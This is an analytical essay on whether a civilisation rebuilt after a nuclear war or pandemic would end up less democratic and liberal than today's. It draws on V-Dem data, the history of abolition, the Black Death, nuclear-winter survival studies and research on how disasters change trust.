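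In the numerical example above, we treated the average of 0.30 as known. In practice we would be unsure of it, and a good score for our own society would be a reason to raise our estimate. If we are as uncertain about the average as about how lucky our own run was, we should attribute half of our society's advantage of 0.10 to structure and half to luck. That raises our estimate of the average to 0.35. The rebuilt society would then score 0.35 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.37. The loss is 0.03, half the original figure, even though our estimate of today's society is still 0.40.

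MacAskill agreed with Simon that the risk from a second attempt at alignment is smaller than his simple model implied. But he replied that cases where AI takeover is nearly certain or nearly impossible matter less for deciding what to do. If nobody can change those odds, he reasoned, alignment work today also achieves little, so we should discount its value along with the value of preventing a second attempt. He added that pandemics seem more like matters of chance than alignment does. Another commenter objected that a world where takeover is very unlikely would still matter, because other catastrophes would then become the main threats to a good future.

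MacAskill's reply also applies to the quality of the rebuilt society. If structural factors determine how democratic a civilisation is when it develops AGI, neither preventing a setback nor most efforts to reform today's institutions can make it more democratic. Someone choosing between the two should therefore compare them in the worlds where luck matters. But an estimate of prevention's total trajectory impact must also include the worlds where structural factors determine the outcome, in which that impact is close to zero.

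### How much luck would survivors keep?

If r were 0, survivors would start again with no trace of the old society's good fortune. This is hard to imagine unless the catastrophe left only small groups who forgot nearly everything. Survivors of a nuclear war would remember elections and courts, and their children would grow up hearing about them. Books are cheap and anyone who can read the language can use them, so a later generation could study constitutions even after a long period of poverty. They would also have a strong economic motive to study the lost civilisation, because old records could show which technologies were worth pursuing.

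Norms may survive better than specialised skills because so many people hold them. MacAskill expects a collapse to destroy much of what is now known about alignment, since only a small community of researchers knows the unwritten part. But if 800 million people survived and the deaths fell evenly, a belief held by 5% of people would still have 40 million supporters. Deaths would probably not fall evenly, so r also depends on where the survivors live. Even if survivors know how elections work, that may not be enough to make a general who loses one give up power. History after plagues and wars offers some evidence on how much survivors keep.

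A slow recovery gives luck more time to fade. If a society keeps 90% of its luck each century and recovers in 100 years, the short end of Rodriguez's best guess, r is 0.9 and the loss in our example is 0.01. If recovery takes 900 years, r is 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, and the loss is about 0.06. After 3,700 years, the long end of her guess, only 2% of the luck is left and the loss is almost the full 0.10.

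But luck could fade in the saved society as well, since a democracy can decline without a nuclear war. The argument therefore holds only if the saved society would have more of its luck left when it develops AGI than the rebuilt society would. The sooner AGI arrives, the more a lucky society loses from a setback. If AGI arrives within 20 years, the saved society has almost no time to lose its luck. If AGI is 300 years away, the saved society would keep about 73% of its luck under the same assumption, while a rebuilt society that took 900 years to recover and another 300 to reach AGI would keep about 28%. The loss from the setback would then be about 0.045 instead of 0.06.

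Using a single value of r also leaves out the possibility that survivors would keep some kinds of luck and lose others. Suppose our advantage of 0.10 consists of good luck worth 0.16 and bad luck worth 0.06. Survivors might preserve the good luck on purpose, by copying constitutions and teaching children about them, while the bad luck disappeared with the governments and armies that embodied it. If they kept 70% of the good luck and 10% of the bad, the rebuilt society would score 0.30 + 0.112 − 0.006 = 0.406, slightly more than the saved society. If they instead kept the weapons but not the constitutions, the rebuilt society would do much worse than the original calculation suggests.

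The value of r could even be negative. Survivors who blamed democracy for the war might reject it so firmly that their society ended up less democratic than the average run. With r at −0.2, the rebuilt society would score 0.28.

A catastrophe can also change a society directly, apart from any luck it removes. Hunger might make people more willing to obey a strongman, while grief might make them more careful with dangerous weapons. If these direct effects lowered the rebuilt society's score by another 0.05, the total loss would be 0.11. If they raised it by 0.06, they would cancel the regression. So even someone who accepts all four premises needs to know how catastrophes change people before concluding that the rebuilt society would be worse.

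### From a worse society to a worse future

The remaining premise is that how good society is when AGI arrives would affect the long run, which requires persistent path-dependence. MacAskill, quoted in Schliesser's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), compares history to molten glass that may at some point cool and become much harder to change. If society stays easy to change for a thousand years after AGI, any advantage the saved society owes to luck may fade too.

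Longtermists, who believe that expected effects on people in the far future should substantially influence present choices, may reply that even a small chance of lasting effects is important. *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* (2022), which criticises longtermism, describes their reasoning that a minuscule chance of affecting trillions of possible lives is still worth taking very seriously. This reasoning can show that the trajectory impact is large in absolute terms, but not that it is large compared with the existential impact, because the same trillions of lives depend on avoiding extinction.

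A lower average quality doesn't always mean a lower expected value, either. Suppose the saved society is certain to score 0.40, while the rebuilt society has a 90% chance of scoring 0.30 and a 10% chance of scoring 0.70. The rebuilt society's average is 0.34, as in the original example. If the value of the future rises steadily with the score, the saved society is the better prospect. But if a very good future requires a score above 0.60, the rebuilt society has a 10% chance of one and the saved society has none. If a score of 0.35 is enough, the saved society is certain to have a very good future and the rebuilt society still has only a 10% chance.

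## Is today's world unusually liberal and democratic?

The regression argument works only if today's world is better than other histories would be at the same level of technology, not just better than the past. If almost every industrial civilisation bans slavery and holds elections, the present could be far better than 1700 and still be ordinary.

### Progress since 1700 and the recent decline

In his post for GiveWell, Beckstead listed social gains of the last few centuries, including democracy, tolerance of religious and philosophical differences, the abolition of slavery, the civil rights movement, women's equality and the lowest rates of violence per person in human history. He knew of no other period with comparable progress.

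Democracy is the easiest of these to measure. The Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) project at the University of Gothenburg collects judgements from more than 4,200 scholars and country experts on 202 countries and territories, going back to 1789. Its Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and combines the quality of elections with civil liberties, the rule of law and limits on the power of presidents and prime ministers. Using this data, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counted 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025. Fifty years earlier there were 36 democracies. Some countries are close to the dividing line, so the true number of democracies in 2025 could be anywhere from 74 to 95.

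The trend looks much worse if we count people instead of countries. Half of the world's population lived in democracies in 2005, but only 26% did in 2025. The share in liberal democracies, which have strong courts and legislatures as well as fair elections, fell from 17% to 7%, partly because the United States lost that status in 2025 for the first time in over 50 years. Weighted by population, the index has dropped 30%, from a peak of 0.39 in 2003 to about 0.27, which is roughly its 1978 level.

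Freedom House's *The Growing Shadow of Autocracy* (2026) also finds a decline, reporting that global freedom fell in 2025 for the twentieth year in a row. Our World in Data's *The world has recently become less democratic* (2022, updated April 2026) reports that the number of people living in democracies fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025. The size of this fall depends heavily on how we classify India, which has 1.4 billion people. V-Dem treats India as an autocracy, while another dataset, the Lexical Index, still treats it as a democracy. Counting India as a democracy would raise the share of the world's population living in democracies in 2025 from 26% to about 44%.

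The world is less democratic on this measure than it was in 2005, but it is still much more democratic than it was in the 19th and early 20th centuries, when hardly anyone had democratic rights. Earlier declines, in the 1930s and again in the 1960s and 1970s, ended in recoveries. However, the saved society's institutions could weaken further before it develops AGI.

### Was the abolition of slavery an accident?

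In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill calls the present level of democratisation "fairly contingent", meaning that it could easily have been different. His most detailed case that moral progress is contingent is about slavery. In *What We Owe the Future*, he argues that slavery ended because campaigners, politicians and enslaved rebels acted against it, and that economic growth alone would not have ended it. According to HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023), almost all current scholarship on abolitionism at least implies that mass opposition to slavery was not inevitable.

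MacAskill relies heavily on the Columbia University historian Christopher Leslie Brown, whose book *Moral Capital* (2006) explains why a campaign against the slave trade began in Britain in the late 1780s and not earlier. In the interview *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown stresses that people had long known slavery was wrong. Almost every ethical tradition had described it as in some way against nature, and slaveholders kept inventing reasons why it was acceptable. But people who were shocked by slavery usually did nothing about it, much as people today may dislike how farms treat animals and still eat meat.

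Brown thinks the American Revolution created the conditions for abolition by turning slavery into a political issue. Until then, everyone in the British Empire except the enslaved had benefited from keeping quiet about slavery. Once Britain and its colonies had quarrelled, American patriots blamed British merchants for the slave trade, while the British blamed American planters. Quakers, whose church tolerated dissent more than most, did much of the organising for the new abolitionist movement. Britain then emerged from the Napoleonic Wars as the most powerful country in the world, and it used diplomatic and military pressure to make other governments end their slave trades. Brown says no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or force.

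This sequence of events could have gone differently at many points. Brown told 80,000 Hours that, given the state of the world in the 18th century, the changes of the 19th were "very unlikely". He also rejected the main economic explanation, the historian Eric Williams's 1944 argument that Britain gave up the slave trade and then slavery because they had become less useful to its economy. Many economic historians who later studied the figures concluded that British slavery would have thrived through the 19th century if the slave trade had continued. Brown knows of no case in the Americas in which slaveholders gave up slavery because it was no longer profitable.

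However, abolitionism took off in the same country as the Industrial Revolution and at about the same time, and Brown accepts that historians have not settled how the two were connected. In *Making Sense of Moral Change* he is also more cautious about how likely abolition was. He denies that it was a natural part of modernisation, but adds that he is "not saying that it was unlikely or highly contingent". He thinks Britain might still have had an antislavery movement, though a different one, if Thomas Clarkson, the most important organiser of the English campaign, had died of smallpox at the age of six.

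Most of this evidence is about when slavery ended. Brown thinks it could have lasted well into the 20th century. Another hundred years of slavery would have been terrible for millions of people, but it wouldn't affect this comparison if slavery still ended before anybody developed AGI. We need to know how often a civilisation with computers would still have legal slavery. Brown gives some reasons why it might. People have used slaves as soldiers, household servants and officials, and for sex, and owners would still want slaves for some of these purposes after machines had replaced field labour. His examples make modern slavery easier to imagine, but we can't infer from them how common it would be.

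Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* criticises MacAskill's account of how slavery ended for emphasising changes in moral belief and neglecting revolution, war and the payments that governments made to slaveowners. Abolition could be just as lucky on this account, because either side can win a war. But the two accounts have different implications for a rebuilt society. Survivors of a nuclear war could still learn from parents and books that slavery is wrong, but they might have no government powerful enough to stop people from taking slaves.

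If abolition was lucky, several of Beckstead's other gains may have been lucky too. Brown says the 19th-century women's rights movement came directly out of the campaign against slavery, and that the American civil rights movement helped make the gay rights movement possible. He expects women would have moved towards equality anyway, but with less energy and experience behind them. One early accident could therefore affect many later reforms, so alternative histories may differ from ours more than they would if each reform had happened independently.

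Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Brown for 80,000 Hours, suggested a way to test whether abolition succeeded by luck. If many related moral reforms began independently at around the same time, they probably had a common cause, such as rising education. If abolition succeeded while similar causes failed, the abolitionists may just have been lucky. The evidence is hard to interpret. Movements for other groups followed, but they learned from the abolitionists, so they were not independent. Animals have gained much less, even though Brown thinks people know that eating them is cruel.

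### Science, industry and the histories that drop out

Joel Mokyr's view that industrialisation depended on an unusual European scientific culture is another reason to think the modern world was unlikely. In Beckstead's summary, members of that culture valued experiments, questioned authority, looked for general laws of nature as Francis Bacon had urged, and wanted to turn their discoveries into useful inventions.

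The philosopher Karim Jebari draws a similar conclusion from the fact that industry, unlike farming, arose only once. *Civilization Re-Emerging After a Catastrophic Collapse* (MichaelA, 2020) summarises a talk in which Jebari called industrialisation a "lucky shot", since China and Bengal seem to have had most of the usual ingredients, including capital-intensive manufacturing, but did not industrialise on their own. MichaelA replies that other societies may not have had time to do so, because industry reached most of the world within decades. Farming spread slowly enough that two societies might develop it independently a thousand years apart.

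The same reply applies to abolition and modern democracy. Both spread quickly from a few powerful countries, so we can't tell whether other societies would have developed them independently a few centuries later. The fact that they began in so few places is therefore weak evidence that they arose by luck.

Even if Mokyr is right, his argument does little to show that our values are better than average for our level of technology. Imagine 100 possible histories, of which only 20 develop a scientific culture. Suppose that 12 of those 20 become democratic, perhaps because people who question authority in science also question it in politics, while only 8 of the other 80 do. Democracy then appears in 20% of all the histories. But the 80 histories without a scientific culture never develop computers, so only the other 20 reach our level of technology. Since 60% of those are democratic, a democracy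 with our technology would not be unusual.

A rebuilt society could be an exception to this pattern. Its engineers might copy engines, and eventually computers, from old books and machines, which was not possible the first time. The society could then reach our level of technology without ever acquiring the habit of questioning authority, and so be less likely to become democratic than other possible societies at that level.

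### Did other societies find democracy for themselves?

The best natural experiments on convergence come from societies that had no contact with one another. David Christian told Beckstead that history had four "world zones" that interacted little: Afro-Eurasia, the Americas, Australasia and the Pacific. He thinks they developed along similar paths at different speeds, though he warned that other historians might disagree. Europeans reached the other zones before any of them had industrialised, so we can compare how the zones farmed and governed themselves, but not how they would have developed with factories and mass education.

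*The distribution of power and inclusiveness across deep time* (Feinman, Stasavage and colleagues, 2026) suggests that shared power was common in preindustrial societies. The researchers placed 40 cases from 31 societies in Europe, Asia and the Americas over the past 5,000 years on a scale from strongly collective to highly autocratic government. Many of these societies left few written records, so the researchers also used the layout of buildings and cities as evidence. For example, Athens had a council house where people could assemble, and the central palace complex in the Maya city of Tikal contained several throne rooms (ASU News, *Deep history of democracy*, 2026).

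Gary Feinman, the lead author, says in Ancient Pages' *Democracy Among Ancient Societies Was Far More Common Than Previously Believed* that some societies elsewhere were as democratic as Athens and Rome. His co-author, the political scientist David Stasavage, concludes that both democracy and autocracy were widespread in the ancient world. Neither a society's population nor its region closely predicted how autocratic it was. Autocracy was more strongly associated with high inequality, spectacular rituals, officials who served the ruler personally, and income that rulers could get without taxing most of their own people.

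These results are evidence that democracy wasn't a single Greek invention that everyone else copied, and that societies don't have to become more autocratic as they grow. But autocracy was also widespread, so the results give no reason to expect most societies to end up democratic.

*Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?* (OscarD, 2026) makes a much rougher count of democracy's origins. OscarD (the screen name of the critic who found Beckstead and MacAskill too confident) had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, list 74 major civilisations and score each one on how democratic it was and how much it owed to earlier democracies. OscarD then quickly checked the borderline cases by hand. This gave about four independent origins: ancient Greece, ancient India, the Iroquois of North America and Tlaxcala in central Mexico. OscarD had previously known only of Athens, and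 concluded that democracy emerges rarely, but perhaps less rarely than expected.

OscarD inferred from this that if more than a few dozen independent states existed after a collapse, at least one would probably develop some democratic features. Simple arithmetic gives a similar answer. Four out of 74 is about 5%, and if each of 36 states independently had that chance, the probability of at least one developing such features would be about 86%. The true rate could well be higher, because many of the 74 civilisations had contact with earlier democracies and so could not have been independent origins. OscarD calls this weak evidence because it is hard to judge how democratic or independent an ancient society was. That seems right, and the scores from Feinman and colleagues suggest that a count of four is too low, at least if we include milder forms of shared rule.

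Neither study provides much evidence about liberal values. V-Dem counts a country as an electoral democracy only if all adults can vote, a test that Athens would fail. Brown notes that slavery was essential to classical Greece and the Roman Republic, and he describes the early United States as a slaveholding republic. People can repeatedly discover that limiting a ruler's power is useful and still exclude most of the population from the benefits.

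### Does wealth make societies liberal?

Modernisation theory is the view that economic development tends to make societies more democratic and tolerant. If it is correct, ancient history matters much less, because a rebuilt society would become more liberal as it grew rich again. OscarD accepts that democracy might have arisen around the time of industrialisation even without Greek or other ancient examples.

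The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel are the best-known defenders of a version focused on values. They use the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs. As Wiblin summarised the pattern to Brown, people in countries that become richer and better educated tend to worry less about survival and care more about expressing themselves. They also tend to move from traditional religious values towards secular ones. Education, office work and spare time could make people more willing to question customs that harm others.

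Brown rejected this explanation of abolition entirely. The richest nations of 18th-century Europe were deeply committed to slavery, Rome was both wealthy and the largest slaveholding society of its time, and rich European countries conquered much of Africa and Asia in the late 19th century. He also suspected that concern about cruelty partly resulted from the antislavery movement. For instance, the campaign against whipping slaves helped turn people against whipping sailors.

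Brown's counterexamples work better against modernisation as an explanation of abolition than against modernisation theory in general. Rome and 18th-century Britain were rich for their time, but most of their people were poor and had little schooling, and the theory is about what happens when ordinary people become educated and secure. Brown had not seen the survey research before the interview and said this was not his field. He also conceded that the strongest economic argument would focus on the middle classes, who were wealthy enough to take part in politics but not to own slaves, and who often resented those who did.

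A deeper problem is that all the countries surveyed share one history. Western countries industrialised early and then greatly influenced everyone else. If they had developed more authoritarian values, newly rich countries might have copied those, and surveys might now suggest that wealth makes people obedient. Wiblin himself raised a similar objection, that the path from wealth to compassion might reflect what happened to become fashionable among elites in powerful countries.

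The V-Dem data does not fit a simple version of the theory either. When countries are weighted by the size of their economies, the average level of democracy has fallen by more than 36% since 2000 and is at its lowest in over 50 years. The rich Gulf monarchies are among the most autocratic countries in the world. But 25 years of decline need not refute a theory about centuries of social change, and Western Europe and North America is still the only region where every country is a democracy.

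Competition could also favour democracy, even if wealth does not create it. In a reply to MichaelA, David Manheim argued that markets and governments that respond to feedback are social technologies with no clearly better alternative. He thought most despotisms would be too unstable to last without control of some vital resource or a worldwide monopoly on power. OscarD argues that, during recovery, the number of surviving communities that become democratic matters less than whether the ones that reindustrialise and spread across the world do. If democratic institutions help economies grow, as OscarD believes, those communities are more likely to be democratic.

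If democracies were rare, this advantage would have to be very large to make a democracy likely to reindustrialise first. Suppose that 2 of 40 surviving states are democratic, and that each is five times as likely to reindustrialise first as any non-democracy. The chance that a democracy comes first is 10 / (10 + 38), or about 21%. If 10 of the 40 were democratic, the same advantage would raise the chance to 50 / (50 + 30), or about 63%. That chance therefore depends on how many democracies survive the catastrophe or emerge soon after it.

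MichaelA was less confident than Manheim that competition favours democracies. Democracies may have done well partly because of the world around them. If most countries had combined modern industry with a Soviet-style government, they might have refused to trade with the few democracies or acted together to weaken them. MichaelA also pointed out that China has grown quickly without becoming democratic, despite repeated predictions that it would. MichaelA acknowledged that these doubts are speculative, but they are a reason to think democracies might not do as well if history went differently.

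### Can we judge our own values fairly?

All this assumes we can recognise a good society when we live in one, even though our society taught us the values we use to judge it. OscarD suggests that the Romans probably congratulated themselves on their moral progress too.

OscarD nevertheless thinks the direct case for moral progress is strong enough to overcome this suspicion. That case rests on the reasons for a particular change rather than on how pleased people are with it. With abolition, for example, enslaved people wanted to be free and took great risks to escape, and Brown's evidence shows that even people in slaveholding cultures felt a need to excuse slavery. We can therefore call abolition an improvement without relying only on modern standards.

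But this reply supports only the claim that we are better than our ancestors. People in another industrial civilisation might also have abolished slavery, and they might have avoided factory farming or nuclear weapons. They too could make a strong direct case that they had made moral progress. To show that our society is above average, we would have to compare it with theirs rather than with our own past.

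We may also be choosing qualities on which we do well. Suppose we scored many societies on ten unrelated qualities, each with a bell-shaped distribution. If we judged each society only by its best quality, the average society would score about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. People in a liberal society who ask how rare liberalism is may be judging their society in a similar way, whereas people in a more equal or more peaceful civilisation would ask how rare equality or peace is.

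OscarD also mentions an argument from observer selection. People in a world without democracies would probably not wonder how often history produces them, so OscarD takes our asking as some evidence that our history is unusually democratic, but is unsure whether the argument works.

We already know how democratic our own world is, so the argument can only change our estimate of the other histories. In the earlier example, which treated all probabilities as equally likely, seeing one democratic civilisation raised our estimate for the next from 1/2 to 2/3. But if only democratic civilisations ask whether they are unusual, everyone who asks will live in a democratic one, even if such civilisations are very rare. On this view, we learn nothing about the others from our own case, and the estimate should stay at 1/2, which would make today's world look more exceptional than an estimate of 2/3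 would.

The opposite conclusion is also defensible. Somebody is more likely to exist and ask the question if democratic civilisations are common, and counting this as evidence brings the estimate back to 2/3. Some undemocratic civilisations would probably ask it too, since Montesquieu compared republics with monarchies while he was a subject of the French crown. The argument is too uncertain to change the estimate much in either direction.

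### How much of the present looks like luck?

Changes since industrialisation are better evidence, because they show that the world can be much more or less democratic with roughly the same technology. More than half of the world's democracies broke down in the 1930s. Beckstead noted that the Second World War could have had a worse outcome, with possible consequences for long-term social progress. The share of people living in democracies has halved since 2005, even though technology has advanced.

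Luck has therefore probably played a large part, but it could have made our history either more or less democratic than average. A victory for Nazi Germany would probably have left fewer democracies. But if China alone had become a stable democracy, about 44% of people would live in democracies today instead of 26%. Almost three-quarters of humanity lives in autocracies, so calling the present level of democracy unusually high requires quite a pessimistic view of how history could otherwise have gone.

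The case that we were lucky is stronger for the abolition of slavery and the movements that grew out of it. Brown's history makes it plausible that some civilisations with our technology would still have slaves, though nobody can say how many. It is therefore reasonable to think, without much confidence, that today's world is somewhat better than average for its level of technology. But hardly anyone now defends slavery, and most survivors of a catastrophe would have grown up believing it is wrong. If most of our good luck lies in beliefs as widely shared as this one, a society that recovered within a few generations would probably keep much of the benefit.

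## What mass catastrophes do to values and institutions

A catastrophe could change how survivors treat one another and who governs them, even though beliefs such as that slavery is wrong might outlast it. MacAskill expects the survivors' culture to be less trusting, cooperative and impartial than today's. Beckstead, in his post for GiveWell, feared that authoritarian states would gain power relative to open societies, especially if most of the deaths were in the places that matter most for science and social progress. Neither effect depends on regression to the mean, so both could happen even if today's world were no better than average.

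A catastrophe changes the makeup of the population, because more people die in some countries than in others. It also changes the survivors. Evidence on where people would survive comes mostly from models of climate and farming, and evidence on how disasters change people comes from history and psychology.

### Who would survive a nuclear winter?

Boyd and Wilson, in *Islands, nuclear winter, and trade disruption as a human existential risk factor*, looked for island nations that could still feed themselves after a nuclear war. They reduced each country's food production by the losses that Xia and colleagues had predicted with climate and crop models. In the worst case, a war between NATO and Russia puts 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, and food production falls by at least 97% in China, France, Russia and the United States. Only 5 of the 38 island nations still produce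 2,200 kilocalories per person per day, roughly what people need to avoid losing weight.

| Country | Kilocalories per person per day in the worst case | People it could feed beyond its own population |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 9,483 | 85 million |
| New Zealand | 4,000 | 4.2 million |
| Iceland | 3,486 | 214,000 |
| Vanuatu | 3,146 | 132,000 |
| Solomon Islands | 2,939 | 231,000 |
| Indonesia | 1,854 | 44 million too few |
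| Philippines | 979 | 61 million too few |

Boyd and Wilson revised some of these figures when a journal published the study, but their main conclusions stayed the same.

Scientists disagree about how much soot a nuclear war would produce. According to *Extinction of the human species*, Xia and colleagues estimate that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, whereas Reisner and colleagues predict less soot and a milder outcome. The amount of soot affects who survives as well as how many. With 5 million tonnes instead of 150 million, modelled food production falls by only about 11% in the United States and 13% in China, so living in the Southern Hemisphere would be much less of an advantage.

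OscarD argues that the countries safest in a severe war are unusually democratic, in reply to the claim that a war would destroy democracies in particular. The United States and Europe would suffer terribly, but so would Russia, China, the Middle East and much of Africa. Relying partly on answers from AI models, OscarD expects the least affected regions to be Australia, New Zealand, southern South America and possibly South Africa.

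A much larger review, *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026), supports most of that list. It drew on 152 documents about which places could best withstand nuclear wars, volcanic eruptions, pandemics and the loss of electricity grids. Australia came up most often as resilient. For disasters that block sunlight, the next best candidates were Argentina, Brazil and New Zealand. Uruguay and Chile also had many advantages.

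The match between safety and democracy is partly a coincidence of geography. No country in the Southern Hemisphere has nuclear weapons, the large southern oceans limit the cooling, and several countries there grow far more food than they eat. But Jehn and colleagues also found that documents about every type of disaster listed democratic government and low inequality as strengths, so democracies may cope better for political reasons too. A small group of researchers who focus on Australia and New Zealand wrote many of the relevant papers, so other countries might look just as safe if anybody had studied them as closely.

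The safest countries have few people, which is a bigger problem for OscarD's reply. Australia and New Zealand have about 31 million. If 800 million people survived, as in Rodriguez's scenario, these two countries would hold only about 4% of the survivors, even if nobody in either of them died. V-Dem counted 26% of people as living in democracies in 2025. For most survivors to come from democracies, people there would have to survive at nearly three times the rate of people elsewhere. That seems unlikely, because North America and Europe would be among the worst places to be. Geography gives good reason to expect that some democracies would survive, but not that most survivors would live in them.

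Other catastrophes would spare different people. Islands had about 65 excess deaths per 100,000 people in the Covid-19 pandemic, compared with 194 elsewhere, and Jehn and colleagues report that the more democratic islands controlled their borders more effectively. A worldwide loss of electricity would be hardest on countries that depend on digital systems, artificial fertiliser and long supply chains, while smallholder farmers who already manage without these would lose the least. The review cites Cuba, a one-party state, as an example of resilience because it has coped with shortages of fuel and fertiliser before. Rich democracies would have no obvious advantage in such a disaster, and might do worse than average.

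### Would the survivors also rebuild?

Australia and New Zealand seem well placed to lead the recovery, and OscarD thinks this matters more than how many democracies survive. The philosopher Toby Ord wrote that it was hard to see why New Zealand would not come through a nuclear winter with most of its technology and institutions intact.

Boyd and Wilson disagree. They think that if ships stopped coming, New Zealand could end up with 18th-century farming and no industry. The country imports all its refined fuel and has closed its only refinery. Its food travels almost entirely by road, and only 1.2% of its vehicles are electric. It makes few of the spare parts its machines need, and some of its banks keep their data overseas. Without shipping, farms might still grow plenty of food that nobody could harvest, refrigerate or deliver. People might then move out of the cities, leaving fewer workers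 to keep the remaining services going.

Australia is in a stronger position, since it produces more than three times as much energy as it uses. But its manufacturing exports are only about 4% of China's on the index that Boyd and Wilson use, and its military ties to the United States could make it a target. If only 5% of China's 1.4 billion people survived, there would still be 70 million of them, more than twice the population of Australia and New Zealand combined, living among the remains of the world's largest manufacturing economy. Australia would still have a working government and enough food during the worst years, which could matter more than population size. But it is far from certain that the safest countries would be the first to rebuild.

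A country might also find it harder to remain a democracy than to survive. According to the table, Australia could feed everyone Indonesia could not and about 41 million others, but that would not cover the whole shortfall in the Philippines. If Australia took in 85 million refugees, they would outnumber the existing population by more than three to one. Australians might refuse to let them in, or admit them without giving them the vote. A country could keep its elections and still become much less concerned about outsiders, which is one of the changes MacAskill fears.

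Governments would also have strong reasons to take emergency powers, because they would need to ration food and fuel, decide who works where, and perhaps defend the coast. A New Zealand study of nuclear war in the 1980s raised the question of whether government control would be possible, or appropriate, in such conditions.

### The Black Death and the end of serfdom

The Black Death is the best-known case of a mass catastrophe that may have improved society for the survivors. Colin Rust, a reader of Beckstead's post, replied that the plague is usually credited with social progress in western Europe. So many people had died that land was plentiful and workers were scarce. Wages rose, peasants could leave one lord for another who paid more, and serfdom, which had tied them to a lord's land, almost disappeared.

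Eastern Europe developed differently. In the centuries after the plague, landlords in Prussia, Poland and Russia took away peasants' freedom to move and forced them to do more unpaid work. Serfdom lasted until the early 19th century in Prussia and until 1861 in Russia. A shortage of workers strengthens peasants' bargaining position, but it also gives lords a stronger motive to stop them from leaving. The outcome depends on whether lords can cooperate to enforce their rules and whether peasants can escape to towns or rival lords. Historians still argue about how much the plague contributed to the difference between east and west. It may have killed fewer people in parts of the east, and growing grain exports to the west gave eastern landlords another reason to want forced labour.

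In *Pandemics and Political Development* (2021), the political scientists Daniel Gingerich and Jan Vogler looked for longer-lasting effects by comparing parts of German-speaking central Europe that the plague had hit hard with parts it had hit less severely. The harder-hit areas were more likely to develop inclusive town governments and to have more equal landownership. When Germany began to hold mass elections in the 19th century, voters in those areas were less likely to follow the wishes of the landed elite. The Nazi Party also won a smaller share of the vote there in 1930 and July 1932.

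If Gingerich and Vogler are right, a catastrophe's effect on institutions can last for almost six centuries. But the plague spread along trade routes, and trading towns might have developed freer politics anyway. Statistical controls can reduce this problem but can't rule it out over such a long period.

Another study of the Black Death in the same region found a much darker legacy. Many Germans blamed Jews for the plague and murdered them. In *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), the economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth compared towns that massacred Jews during the plague with towns that had Jewish communities but no recorded massacre. Attacks on Jews in the 1920s were about six times as likely in the towns with medieval massacres. Those towns also gave the Nazis more votes, deported more Jews after 1933 and sent more letters to the antisemitic newspaper *Der Stürmer*.

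Voigtländer and Voth use the massacres mainly as a sign of how antisemitic a town already was. Their results show that local attitudes can persist for centuries, even through a catastrophe that kills a third or more of the population, but not that the plague created the hatred. This is evidence that survivors would keep much of the old culture, both good and bad. Persistence was weaker in cities with more trade or immigration, so a nuclear winter that forced millions of people to move might break more local traditions than the plague did.

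The economic mechanism may not carry over to a nuclear war either. The plague killed people but left their fields, tools and animals, so each survivor had more to work with. A nuclear winter would destroy harvests faster than it killed people. For the first decade there would be too many workers for the available food, and hungry people have little power to bargain. Labour might become scarce once sunlight returned and farmers could use the empty land again, but by then the survivors could already have new masters. A modern pandemic would be more like the plague, though employers could replace some of the missing workers with machines.

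### Do disasters make people less trusting?

Living through war seems to make people more cooperative in at least some ways. *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (Bauer et al., 2016) reviewed nearly 20 studies, which used surveys and behavioural experiments from more than 40 countries. People who had suffered more violence usually took part in more community groups and behaved more generously than people who had suffered less. The pattern appeared across many wars, and often years after the fighting had ended.

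This contradicts the simplest version of MacAskill's prediction, but it may support a narrower one. Bauer and colleagues found some signs that the extra cooperation was mainly with people's own group. After a war, people in a village could become more generous to each other while trusting strangers less. MacAskill lists impartiality separately from cooperation. Impartiality may matter more for the long-run future, because most of the people and other beings a civilisation affects will not belong to its rulers' group.

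These studies mostly compare people within the same country who had more or less contact with violence. They can't measure how a war changes the whole country, because even people who escaped the violence lived through its economic and political effects. Nearly all the wars also left the outside world intact, so survivors could still draw on foreign markets and aid agencies. Without outside trade or aid, survivors might compete with their neighbours for food rather than join committees with them.

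Threats may also make societies stricter. The psychologist Michele Gelfand and a large team surveyed 6,823 people in 33 countries for *Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures* (2011). "Tight" cultures have stronger norms than "loose" ones and are less tolerant of people who break them. Countries that had suffered more natural disasters, disease and conflict with their neighbours tended to be tighter. The correlation with natural disasters was about 0.47, so differences in disasters would account for roughly a fifth of the variation in tightness. Tighter countries also tended to have more autocratic governments.

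If threats cause tightness, a catastrophe could make survivors less open to new moral ideas, as MacAskill expects. But a comparison of 33 countries is weak evidence of causation, because neighbouring countries share many other features. One of the strongest correlations in the study, about 0.77, was between tightness and population density in 1500. A catastrophe that killed most of humanity would make the world more dangerous but also much less crowded, so it is unclear even from this study whether survivors would become stricter in the long run.

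The Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013) gives a more direct reason for pessimism. People who are poor or frightened have less energy to care about the suffering of others, especially of beings unlike themselves. Wars also tend to lead to more wars, as each side retaliates and insists that the other started it. The essay also mentions evidence in the other direction. In the Robbers Cave experiment of 1954, two hostile groups at a summer camp became friendlier when they had to work together on shared problems. Many of the people its author knew who cared most about reducing suffering had been through severe trauma or depression.

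The summer camp is a poor model for a famine because the campers had problems they could solve only by cooperating, whereas two communities with only enough grain for one have a reason to fight. Communities might still cooperate to repair a dam or stop an epidemic. Whether they did would depend largely on how quickly food stopped being the main problem.

People with some personalities could be more likely to survive a catastrophe than others. OscarD suggests that ruthless people might do better immediately after a war, by looting, but that well-coordinated communities would do better over several years. OscarD leans towards cooperators having the overall advantage. The effect would probably be modest either way. If 10% of people were ruthless and they were twice as likely to survive as everyone else, they would make up about 18% of the survivors. That could be enough to damage trust in some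 places, but differences in survival alone would not make a mostly cooperative population mostly ruthless.

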